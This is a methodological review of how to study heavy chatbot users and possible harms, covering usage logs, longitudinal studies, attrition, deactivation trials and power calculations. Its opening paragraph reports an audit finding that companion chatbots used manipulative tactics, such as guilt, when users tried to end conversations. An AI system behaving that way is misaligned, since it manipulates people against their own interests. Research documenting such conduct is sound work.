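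A company that charges by the amount of use is more like a casino, because its heaviest users bring in the most revenue. But an employer often pays the bill, and can stop if the work isn't worth the money. Companies that sell advertising earn more when users give them more time and attention, as on social media. Harvard reports that many consumer AI apps make money from engagement, and that an audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used manipulative tactics when users tried to end a conversation. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving.

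These differences also affect measurement. A daily message limit flattens the top of the distribution of use, just as Norway's loss limits do for gambling losses. If use looks less concentrated on a free plan than on an expensive one, the cause could be the limit rather than a difference between the users. Researchers should record each person's plan and its limits, and be cautious when comparing, for example, a companion app paid for by advertising with a coding assistant paid for by an employer.

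### What reliance on industry data did to gambling research

Gambling companies have the best records, but they have seldom shared them. Forrest and McHale suggest that companies worry about revealing their strategies to rivals and about results that make them look bad. The seven British companies did cooperate, but they required the researchers to use the full sample in every analysis, which prevented comparisons between companies, and to share the data with nobody outside the project. Other researchers therefore can't check the calculations or find out whether one company depended much more than the rest on its biggest customers.

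The study also appeared in 2024, five years after the period it covers. Gambling changes slowly enough that the results still have some use, but a chatbot study with the same delay would describe products that no longer exist.

Company records, like chat logs, also miss what people do on other companies' services, and they don't show who has a gambling problem. Researchers have mostly had to choose between accurate spending records with no measure of harm and surveys that measure harm but give inaccurate figures for spending. This helps explain why they know much more about where gambling revenue comes from than about who is harmed.

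Some researchers have had better access. Norsk Tipping, a state-owned monopoly that covers most legal gambling in Norway, gave Rossow and colleagues its data without restrictions. But no major chatbot company is state-owned.

Other researchers have obtained data without relying on gambling companies. Marionneau, Lahtinen and Nikkinen (2023), in *Gambling among indebted individuals*, used bank records from 23,231 people who had applied to a Finnish debt service. The records covered payments to many gambling companies, and the top 5% of gamblers made almost half of all deposits. But everyone in the sample was seeking help with debt, and the service warned that it would reject heavy gamblers, which probably deterred some of them from applying. The applicants also hadn't been told that researchers might use their data. To protect their privacy, the service shared only their ages, loans and gambling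 transactions, so the researchers had little information to explain why some people lost so much.

Bank records would be much less useful for studying chatbots than for studying gambling, because a monthly subscription costs the same whether someone uses it for five minutes or nine hours a day. Logs from phones and browsers could cover several companies, but they wouldn't show what people use the chatbots for. Chatbot providers can link use and harm directly by surveying people whose logs they already hold. OpenAI did this in its study of emotional engagement, but with only about 400 people. To avoid repeating the gambling researchers' experience, outside researchers would need to agree in advance that they can compare companies, publish unwelcome results and let others check their work.

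## Following heavy users over time

A survey linked to usage records can identify heavy users in distress, but it can't show whether the distress came before or after the heavy use. To find out, researchers need a longitudinal study.

### Why a service's figures change

Suppose emotional conversations rise from 5% of a chatbot's traffic in January to 10% in December. Individual users may have become more emotional. The people who joined during the year may also have differed from existing users from the start, which was the main explanation at Copilot, where individual habits stayed very stable. Or the company may have released a warmer model that changed everyone's conversations at once.

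Comparing different people on a single date can't show whether users change over time. If users with two years' experience have more emotional conversations than newcomers, they may have grown more attached, or less attached users may have quit.

Following the same people over time rules out changes caused by new users joining, but not changes caused by a new model. Among the 300 people who donated their histories to Karnam and colleagues, the share of conversations in which the person followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and the change was clearest after the release of GPT-4o. A model that makes more suggestions could produce this increase even if people were no more likely to follow each one. Researchers therefore need to record which model wrote each reply.

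The timing of a jump in use can suggest its cause. If use jumps in the same week among people who joined last month and people who joined last year, a new release is a likely cause. If it jumps around each person's sixth month, whatever the date, growing experience is more likely. But someone's time as a user always equals today's date minus their start date, so statistics alone can't fully separate the steady effects of experience, calendar time and joining date.

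*Smartphone Dependence, Sleep Quality, and Suicidal Ideation Across Adolescence*, a six-year study, accounted for the sudden arrival of COVID-19 by estimating a separate average level of smartphone dependence for the later waves. Dependence was 1.22 points higher in those waves, but the pandemic may not explain all of the increase because the adolescents had also grown older. A chatbot study could treat a major model release the same way, though the release might not explain all of any change it found.

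### A workable design

Ideally, a study enrols people before they become heavy users. A provider could invite a random sample of new accounts. If 1% of those enrolled later became some of the heaviest users, a study of 20,000 people would include about 200 of them. Interviewing all 20,000 would be impractical, but collecting their usage metadata and giving them a two-minute questionnaire would be affordable. Outside researchers could recruit people whose use is likely to grow, such as new university students or employees whose company has just bought licences, though neither group represents users in general.

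People who are already heavy users can donate their chat histories, which record part of their past use. The histories that Karnam and colleagues collected go back as far as December 2022. But researchers can't use a donated history to recover answers to questions that nobody asked at the time, such as how well the person was sleeping.

After enrolment, software can record use continuously. *Safety Nudges* used a Chrome extension to collect participants' conversations, and screened people on whether they used chatbots for at least an hour a day. Participants had to choose either ChatGPT or Claude and use only that one for two weeks. This restriction simplifies a short experiment, but in a year-long study it would hide the switching between chatbots that researchers need to see. A desktop extension also doesn't record phone use, so participants would need to share their phone's record of time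 spent in each chatbot app.

Frequent surveys have to be very short. In *Beyond Her* (2026), 102 users of role-play companions reported their mood with emojis three times a day for 14 days, and filled in longer questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end. Few people would put up with that for a year, but many might accept a week of it every three months. The study recruited only experienced users to avoid the effects of novelty, so it couldn't observe how their habits began.

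The study has to keep following people who stop using the chatbot or move to another one. The provider sees only an inactive account, whether the person has recovered, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital. Researchers need contact details that don't depend on the service, and permission from the start to ask people why they left.

### Extreme days and what follows them

Regression to the mean can make heavy users seem to recover when nothing has happened. An unusually long day with a chatbot partly reflects passing circumstances, such as a deadline or a sleepless night, which probably won't recur on the next day that researchers measure. If two measurements have the same mean μ, the same spread and a correlation of ρ, the expected later value for someone who first measured x is

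μ + ρ(x − μ).

Suppose people average 30 minutes a day with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, and ρ is 0.6. Someone who used the chatbot for 150 minutes, three standard deviations above average, would be expected to use it for 102 minutes on the later day. This expected drop, to 1.8 standard deviations above average, requires no intervention. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between the two measurements. Because chatbot use is so skewed, the actual drop could be larger or smaller, but a provider can estimate it by applying the same selection rule to old records.

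OpenAI's power users are especially prone to regression to the mean, because one day in the top 1,000 was enough to enter the cohort. If the company had sent each new member a message suggesting a break, their use would almost certainly have fallen even if nobody had read the message. Their mood might have improved too, if people tend to feel worst on their days of heaviest use.

One remedy is a separate selection period. Researchers could choose people by their use in March, discard the March figures and take April as the baseline. If the correlation between any two months is 0.6, a group chosen for use three standard deviations above average in March would average 1.8 standard deviations above it in both April and May, and the false decline would disappear. If the correlation is weaker between months that are further apart, some of the decline would remain.

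Averaging several baseline days also helps. With k days, and the same correlation between any two of them, the ρ in the formula becomes

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.6, users selected on one day's use are expected to keep 0.6 of their distance from the mean, compared with 0.75 for those selected on a two-day average and 0.91 for a seven-day average. Someone whose average over a week was three daily standard deviations above the mean would fall only to about 2.7.

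The most reliable remedy for regression to the mean is a comparison group chosen by the same rule. Both groups then regress, and only the difference between them needs explaining. The control group in the study by Phang and colleagues can't be used this way, because it was a random sample of voice users and regression would not be expected to lower its average.

Regression to the mean can also make results seem to contradict each other. In the 28-day trial that Phang and colleagues ran alongside their study of logs, people who socialized less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to socialize less by the end (−0.22). Yet the least social participants tended to socialize slightly more by the end than at the start, while the most social tended to socialize less. Phang and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as a possible reason,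 since unusually low or high first scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average.

### One slope per user

To see how power users changed over about three months, Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier on each day. They fitted a straight line through each person's daily shares and used its slope as the average change per day. Most people's lines were flat or falling, and a small group's were rising. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the changes came from the model or from events in people's lives.

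They calculated slopes only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the top half of the cohort, probably because slopes from fewer days are noisier. If every daily figure is equally reliable, a slope from three consecutive days is about 11 times as uncertain as one from 14. But the rule also excludes anyone who used the AI very heavily for one week and then left.

Tracking began when a person entered the cohort, so the first point on many of the lines was probably the extreme day. If a classifier flagged 60% of someone's conversations on that day and 10% on each of the next 13, the fitted line would fall from about 23% to 4%, even though the person's behavior didn't change after the first day. If people's heaviest days are also unusually emotional, this effect could account for some of the falling slopes. Refitting the lines without the entry day would be an easy way to check.

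A straight line can also give very different users the same slope. Someone with no flagged conversations, someone with 60% flagged every day, and someone who went through a crisis in the middle of the period and recovered could all have a slope of zero. Because the slope is based on proportions, it can hide growth in the number of flagged conversations.

Researchers could avoid most of this by reporting each person's starting level and number of conversations next to the slope, and by plotting weekly averages. To find out how many rising slopes are due to chance, they could shuffle the order of each person's days, refit the lines and count how many still rise steeply.

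### Does distress come first?

Researchers usually test whether distress leads to use, or use to distress, with a cross-lagged panel model. It estimates whether earlier use predicts later distress among people who started with the same level of distress, and whether earlier distress predicts later use among people who started with the same level of use. If distress predicts later use but use does not predict later distress, that is some evidence that distress comes first.

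This model does not separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. Suppose Ana usually spends four hours a day with a chatbot and scores 12 on a distress scale, while Ben usually spends twenty minutes and scores 4. Perhaps Ana has been lonely since childhood, which explains both her heavy use and her distress. A single questionnaire measures that loneliness imperfectly, so adjusting for her first distress score removes only part of its influence.

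A random-intercept cross-lagged panel model estimates each person's usual level and analyzes only departures from it. Suppose Ana usually spends four hours a day with the chatbot and has a distress score of 12. The model can test whether her distress rises above 12 after a month in which she spends six hours a day, and whether her use rises above four hours after a month in which her distress reaches 15. Differences between her usual levels and Ben's don't affect the comparison. *Re-examining the pain–depression vicious cycle in knee osteoarthritis* uses the model to test whether pain leads to depression or depression to pain. The model needs at least three waves of measurement, because two aren't enough to separate someone's usual level from a temporary change.

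This model handles lasting causes of distress much better than the simpler one, but not new causes. If Ana loses her job, she might start chatting more that week and become depressed a month later, and the chatbot would look responsible in the model's results. Surveys can also be too far apart to show whether distress or use rose first. If a bad evening leads to a long chat the same night, surveys every six months will show only that the two rise together. Brief daily questions are much better for finding the order. Random assignment is the best protection against a cause that nobody measured.

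### What the first studies found

The largest recent studies lost many of their participants:

| Participants | Surveys | At the start | In every wave | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese adolescents | 2, in spring and autumn | 5,057 | 3,843 (76%) | Five-item dependence scale |
| Adults in four countries | 4, over a year | 2,149 | 979 (46%) | How often they used chatbots socially |
| US users of Character.AI | 2, about a year apart | 1,182 | 439 (37%) | Intensity, companionship and self-disclosure |

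*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the previous section's estimates of AI dependence among Chinese adolescents, which rose from 17.14% to 24.19%. Its analysis covers the 3,843 who answered both times, so a change in who took part probably doesn't explain the rise. In that group, the number classed as dependent would have grown from about 659 to 930.

It is less clear what they were dependent on. Students rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree) and counted as dependent if their average was above 2. If 2 meant "disagree", a student who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would have counted as dependent. The share who reported losing control of their use rose less, from 15.7% to 19.9%.

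The questionnaire also covered voice assistants such as Siri. Huang and colleagues date the surveys to 2022, but the definition of AI they report giving students mentions ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot, neither of which was available that spring. Either the date or the definition reported for the first survey must be wrong, and the percentages are a poor guide to chatbots today.

In the study's other main result, depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI (standardized coefficients of 0.10 and 0.08), while dependence predicted neither (0.02 for both). Using AI to escape from problems or to avoid being alone partly explained the link. This fits the idea that distress comes first, but with only two waves of data, Huang and colleagues couldn't separate temporary changes from lasting differences between students.

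Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* had four waves, and its results depended on the measure. An increase in social chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use didn't predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that only 26–30% of participants used chatbots socially at all in any given wave, so the study provides little evidence about the heaviest users.

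The Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues examines heavy use more directly. People who kept interacting intensively with the app had slightly lower well-being a year later, even after adjustment for initial well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which Zhang and colleagues consider the main explanation. But the study measured in-person time only in the second survey, so the same pattern could appear if these users had few friends all along.

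Studies of students have also produced mixed results. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots later had more social anxiety, which predicted loneliness. But higher perceived support also predicted slightly lower loneliness in the next wave. The study had three waves but used the simpler kind of cross-lagged model, so lasting differences between students could explain part of both results.

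All of these studies relied on self-reported use, and none selected participants for being in the top 1% of users. The evidence that distress leads people to use chatbots is somewhat more consistent than the evidence that chatbot use leads to distress. But it comes mostly from ordinary users, and the heaviest users may differ.

### When the people who leave are the ones affected

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 heavy users, 200 get worse over the next year. If 30% of those 200 and 70% of the rest answer the final survey, the researchers will hear from 620 people, of whom 60 got worse. They will report a rate of 9.7% when the true rate is 20%. The study of Ash by Van Swearingen and colleagues ran this kind of risk because it included only people who completed both questionnaires.

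Without further information, researchers can only work out the lowest and highest possible rates, which are 6% if none of the 380 missing people got worse and 44% if all of them did. They can get a much better estimate by making a serious effort to reach a random sample of the missing people by phone or letter. If they reached 60 and found that 22 had got worse, their estimate for everyone in the study would be close to 20%.

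In the Character.AI study, heavier users were less likely to complete the second survey, with each standard deviation increase in interaction intensity associated with about 37% lower odds. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return. Most of the loss occurred because almost 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them, and the researchers had no other way to contact them. Of the roughly 478 people they could still contact, 439 (about 92%) took part. Collecting email addresses might have saved much of the sample, but would have made participants somewhat less anonymous.

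Zhang and colleagues adjusted for participants who didn't return with a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and uses it to correct the results. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. The strongest predictor of returning was the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific. That seems a reasonable choice, but it may have another connection to the outcome, because people who spend a lot of time on paid surveys may also see less of their friends.

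Zhang and colleagues recorded zero use for the 108 people who had quit, but they describe this group in one place as having given up Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots. A score of zero would be badly wrong for someone who had moved their companion to ChatGPT. The results were similar without these 108 people, but a future study should ask about chatbot use across all providers.

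### The missing first conversation

Most datasets begin after many of their users had already started using conversational AI. Hicke and Tomlinson used a three-month gap to identify new Copilot users. This is a sensible workaround, but it counts people who returned after a long break as beginners, as well as people who had used ChatGPT every day for a year.

People's first few conversations with a chatbot seem to shape how they use it later. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening prompts of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 people. Users settled into their own ways of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations, and phrases from those early attempts were 5 to 50 times as likely to recur later. People who varied their phrasing more at first also kept using the service for longer. These habits weren't entirely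 fixed, since a switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 set off a new round of experimenting. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether emotional habits form as quickly. If they do, a study that begins in a person's second year of use will miss the period when they form.

Like surveys of current users, late enrolment also misses people who quit early. Providers can show how much of each person's history is missing by sharing the date the account was opened. Researchers without that date can ask participants when they began using AI regularly. This is also useful in itself, because *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that the effect of giving up AI depended on how long people had had a ChatGPT account, not on their daily hours of use.

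### The clinical case for whole trajectories

Clinicians want to follow people over time because the reported crises often developed gradually. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that risk often builds over days or weeks, while most safety tests grade a single reply or a short scripted exchange. Newer tests tend to stop at five turns, but harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Models' performance can also decline during a conversation. In a test OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 responded less well to suicide and self-harm risk as the number of earlier messages increased, while the October version was more stable.

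Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to assess whole dialogues and report when the first warning sign appeared, how it developed, and whether the chatbot offered help early and kept offering it. For heavy users, the assessment should span multiple conversations, because someone may start a new chat every night about the same fear.

Even a complete transcript has limits, because two people can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind. Morrin and colleagues point out that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. Someone can also stop sleeping or seeing friends without a single unsafe message in the log. Morrin and colleagues propose asking people after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then checking how they slept. They also want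 researchers to link donated transcripts, with consent, to hospital admissions and other health records.

Young people prompt some of the greatest concern, but Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no research that followed them over time to see how chatbot conversations affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help. In simulated conversations, chatbots often missed warning signs spread over several messages, which is how many adolescents reveal them.

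Like the 185 reports of harm, most of the cases used to argue for studying trajectories became known because they ended badly. Researchers would also have to follow people whose conversations began the same way but who turned out to be fine.

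## Experiments that test whether heavy use causes harm

Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not guards against unmeasured causes, which can bias even a long study of heavy users. The groups should start out about equally lonely, busy and unwell, so a later difference between them comes from the chatbot or from chance. But hardly any experiments have randomly assigned how much people use a chatbot.

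### The 28-day OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial alongside OpenAI's platform study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, and Phang and colleagues summarize them. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them new ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who completed the study received $100 each.

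The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of ChatGPT with one of three daily tasks. The versions were text, a neutral, professional voice, and a more expressive "engaging" voice. The tasks were to discuss a personal topic (such as a treasured memory), a non-personal one (such as learning to budget), or anything the participant chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

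On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Every condition involved a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. A group without AI is feasible even for companion apps. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one in its trial of Replika and checked that participants did their assigned task every day.

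The comparison between voice and text is stronger, but adjusting for time spent weakened it. After this adjustment, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use, than those assigned to text. But the version people were assigned affected how long they used it. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so six minutes was typical with the engaging voice but high for text. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore means comparing different kinds of people. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they spent, would be safer.

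Dropout is another weakness, because 61% of the people recruited aren't in the results. The nine conditions ended up with similar numbers of people (109 on average, and at least 99), which is mildly reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each condition.

### Nobody was assigned to heavy use

Phang and colleagues also ranked participants by their total time with ChatGPT. By the end of the trial, those in the highest deciles socialized less, and their emotional dependence and problematic use had increased. This result is observational because the researchers randomized voice, text and task, but participants chose how much longer than five minutes to use ChatGPT. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen fewer people just because of that.

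The trial took its baseline scores for emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so it would have missed any effect that appeared within days.

The top decile holds only about 98 people, which would be about 11 per condition if they were spread evenly. That is too few to show whether one version of ChatGPT is worse for heavy users than another. They were also spread unevenly, with more of them in the condition that combined the engaging voice with a free choice of topic than in any other.

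The participants were also not very heavy users. On average, they spent 5.3 minutes a day on the study account, and the heaviest averaged just under 28 minutes. A programmer who works with a coding assistant for nine hours a day uses AI about 20 times as much as the heaviest did.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to varying the amount of use. They had 2,026 British adults talk with a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 have a single session. Within each group, they randomly assigned how warm and friendly the chatbot was and whether the conversations were about personal matters or politics, but they didn't assign people to the two groups at random. At the end, 44% of the daily group and 28% of the single-session group chose to say goodbye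 to the chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues caution that the difference can't be read as causal.

In the daily group, people who were already heavy AI users felt sadder when conversations ended than people who had rarely or never used AI, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. This is a good reason to study heavy users separately, but it doesn't show that their past use made them more vulnerable, because this comparison is also between people who differed before the trial began.

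### Two weeks without AI

In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use AI and randomly assign some of them to stop. They can then study habits that took years to form, which they couldn't do by giving people new accounts. In November 2026, Dora Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. Giving the control group a short break made the two groups' experiences more alike, which should make people less likely to drop out or to give the answers they think the researchers want.

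A Chrome extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked each person's ChatGPT history for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect someone using Gemini on their phone, so the researchers would know only if the person admitted it, and people in the 14-day group had a reason not to because their $80 bonus depended on compliance. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group had fully complied, as far as the researchers could tell.

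Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.03), which is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving up AI had no effect.

The 14-day group also reported more social support and met more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked a chatbot for, such as recipes or ideas for work. This is a plausible explanation for the fall in loneliness, particularly as 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. According to the abstract, the group also spent more time socializing, but the average difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), although it grew over the two weeks.

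Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. They designed the study to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The 14-day group could earn $80 for giving up AI, and the control group only $5.71. That probably helps explain why 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the estimate would be biased, though weighting for dropout gave similar results. OpenAI helped pay participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

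### Who would stop for $40 a week?

To enter the study, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of 7,900 people screened, 2,895 said they were, and 1,250 met all the criteria. The rule makes sense because people who don't intend to stop would ruin the experiment, but it probably excludes many of the people most attached to AI and those who need it for their jobs.

Suppose 70% of ordinary users would accept the offer but only 20% of the heaviest 1% would. The heaviest users would then make up 0.3% of those willing to take part, so a sample of 625 would include about two of them instead of six.

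The resulting error could go in either direction. People who refuse $40 might benefit most from a break, or they might be harmed most, perhaps because the chatbot helps them manage a disability. Some people who accept may already have wanted to cut down. Researchers could learn more by asking everyone for the smallest payment they would accept and comparing the logged use of people who named $20, $40 and $400. They could also offer the $400 group a higher payment, or a milder restriction such as no AI after 10 p.m.

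### Years of use, hours of use

The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts (a difference of −0.109 per standard deviation of account age, p = 0.02). It didn't vary with self-reported daily use time (0.002, p = 0.97), which at first sight suggests that hours of use don't change the effect.

However, errors in self-reported use could hide a real relationship. If reported and true time correlate at 0.38, as in the social media studies, a true difference of −0.109 per standard deviation of daily time would shrink to about −0.04 in the data. If daily time was measured with the same precision as account age, an effect of that size would be too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers collected ChatGPT usage data from some participants, and repeating the test with logged time would be a much better check.

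Participants who had joined ChatGPT in 2022 benefited more from giving up AI, but their account age may not be the reason, because the experiment randomized only who gave up AI. Early users may also differ from later ones in age, occupation or temperament, and any of these could explain the larger benefit.

Two weeks after the experiment, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had given up AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the control group (by 0.16 standard deviations) and reported using AI much less. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in logged use wasn't significant.

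People may have overestimated how much they had changed. They may also have cut down on other assistants, which ChatGPT's records wouldn't show. Or the records may have been too noisy. For time spent, the reported p-value of 0.80 implies a standard error about four times the size of the estimated drop, so the estimate is too imprecise to confirm or contradict what people said.

### Prompting people to use less

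An encouragement design includes people who would never agree to stop completely. Researchers randomly choose who gets a prompt to use the chatbot less, and recipients are free to ignore it. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) explains that the design suits cases where researchers can't randomize a treatment but can randomize encouragement to take it.

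Let Z be 1 for people who get the prompt and 0 for everyone else, D the minutes they use the chatbot each day, and Y their loneliness. The estimated effect of one extra minute is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]).

Dividing the prompt's effect on loneliness by its effect on use gives the effect of each extra minute of use. If the prompt lowers loneliness by 0.04 standard deviations and use by 20 minutes a day, each extra daily minute raises loneliness by 0.002 standard deviations, and an extra hour raises it by 0.12. This method doesn't require comparing people who chose to cut down with people who didn't.

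The division is valid only under certain assumptions. Researchers must assign the prompt at random, and the prompt must change use, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a meaningless answer. The prompt must also affect loneliness only by changing use. A message that suggests calling a friend would violate this assumption, since the call might reduce loneliness even if the person then chatted for as long as usual. The last assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, is that the prompt doesn't lead anyone to use the chatbot more, as it might if it irritated them.

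Even if all of this holds, the result is the average effect on people who cut down because of the prompt, not on all users. *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) notes that the standard method identifies only a local average effect of this kind. When use is measured in minutes, the estimate gives the most weight to those who cut down most. People who want to stop but can't are the ones who best fit the definition of problematic use, yet they contribute nothing to the estimate. A trial of this kind that found no harm would therefore provide very little evidence about them.

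The division can change a result a lot. In an experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied customer service agents who could use an AI assistant but often didn't. The effects of using it were about four times as large as the effects of having access, which implies that access raised use by roughly 25 percentage points. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), permission to use ChatGPT raised the fraction of essays detected as AI-written by 0.222, and the estimated effect of actual use was 0.318. The ratio of the first number to the second suggests that permission raised use by about 70 percentage points, much more than access did at Alibaba.

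The engaging voice in the OpenAI and MIT trial would be a poor encouragement. It raised use by almost two minutes a day, but it also changed what the chatbot said and how it sounded, and either change could affect loneliness directly. A prompt or a time limit that left the chatbot itself unchanged would be much better.

### Outages, bans and free subscriptions

Sometimes a company or government changes people's access to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to any individual user. Researchers can treat this as a natural experiment, although they have to argue that nothing else changed at the same time.

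Outages are the simplest natural experiment. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell while ChatGPT was down, which is good evidence that investors were using it. But outages don't happen at random. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that disruption to Claude clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models, when people's use was changing anyway. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people's behavior during an outage with the same people's behavior at the same hour in other weeks.

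Most outages are also too short to affect friendships or depression, so they are more useful for studying immediate reactions. If ChatGPT fails at 1 a.m., for example, researchers could use phone records to see whether people who usually talk to it at that hour go to sleep, open another chatbot or keep trying to reconnect.

A ban lasts longer, but determined users can get around it. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT immediately reduced software developers' productivity there by 8.7%. The study warns that some developers may have kept their access through a VPN, which would make the measured effect too small. The heaviest users have the most reason to keep access. If half of them kept it and were unaffected by the ban, the estimate for heavy users would be half the true effect on those who lost access.

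People can usually choose whether to take advantage of a price change. In November 2025, OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a plan with higher limits and longer memory, if they signed up during a promotional period (Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4*). Those who signed up probably expected to use ChatGPT more, so comparing them with people who didn't would mix the effects of use with differences that existed before the offer. A better comparison would be between everyone who was eligible, whether or not they signed up, and similar users in a country without the offer.

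Such offers could be especially informative about heavy use, because a message limit matters only to people who reach it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, the plan allows ten times as many messages as the free one. A provider could identify people who regularly hit the free limit before the offer and see whether they slept, worked or socialized differently afterward than similar people in places without the offer. The plan's longer memory would still complicate the comparison, because it changes the chatbot as well as how much people use it.

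A change that reaches everyone on the same day avoids the problem of who signs up. Shi and colleagues studied such a change, which came in February 2025 when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search function to people without accounts. Households already using ChatGPT anonymously got access on a date they couldn't choose. The study was about web searches, but researchers could use the same approach to study well-being if they were already surveying people when a change arrived.

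### When a companion changes overnight

A 2026 Harvard study examined two updates that altered a chatbot's personality. In February 2023, Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that Julian De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products and compared those from the 30 days before each update with those from the 30 days after.

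The share of posts with negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and about 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "suicide".

The change in the forums was large and came at the right time, so the updates almost certainly caused it. It's much less clear how many people became distressed, since an unpopular update also brings unhappy people to a forum. If a forum that normally had 1,000 posts a month, 13% of them negative, received 400 extra complaints, the negative share would rise to 38% without any change in the mood of its regular members. De Freitas also notes that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and that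 their posts aren't clinical assessments.

The study is also about losing a chatbot rather than using one, and someone may grieve for a companion that was doing them good. To find out whether the companion had been harmful, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and see whether their sleep, friendships and mood ended up better or worse than before the update.

### How many heavy users a trial needs

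Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. For a trial that divides n people equally between two groups, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting is about

5.6 / √n

standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level and without adjustment for starting scores. Here is what that means for three trials of the size described above, if each had just two groups:

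| People in the trial | Everyone | Heaviest 10% | Heaviest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| 981 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| 2,026 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 1.2 |

An effect of two standard deviations would be very large, about 20 times the fall in loneliness in the deactivation experiment. None of these trials could detect a realistic effect in the heaviest 1% of its own participants, who might not be among the heaviest 1% of the service's users.

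Measuring people before the trial makes it possible to detect smaller effects. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the starting score reduces the smallest detectable effect by 40%. Repeated surveys also help, which is how the deactivation experiment could detect an effect of 0.10 with 625 people. But even with a 40% reduction, the smallest detectable effect for the heaviest 1% of users stays above 0.7 in all three rows.

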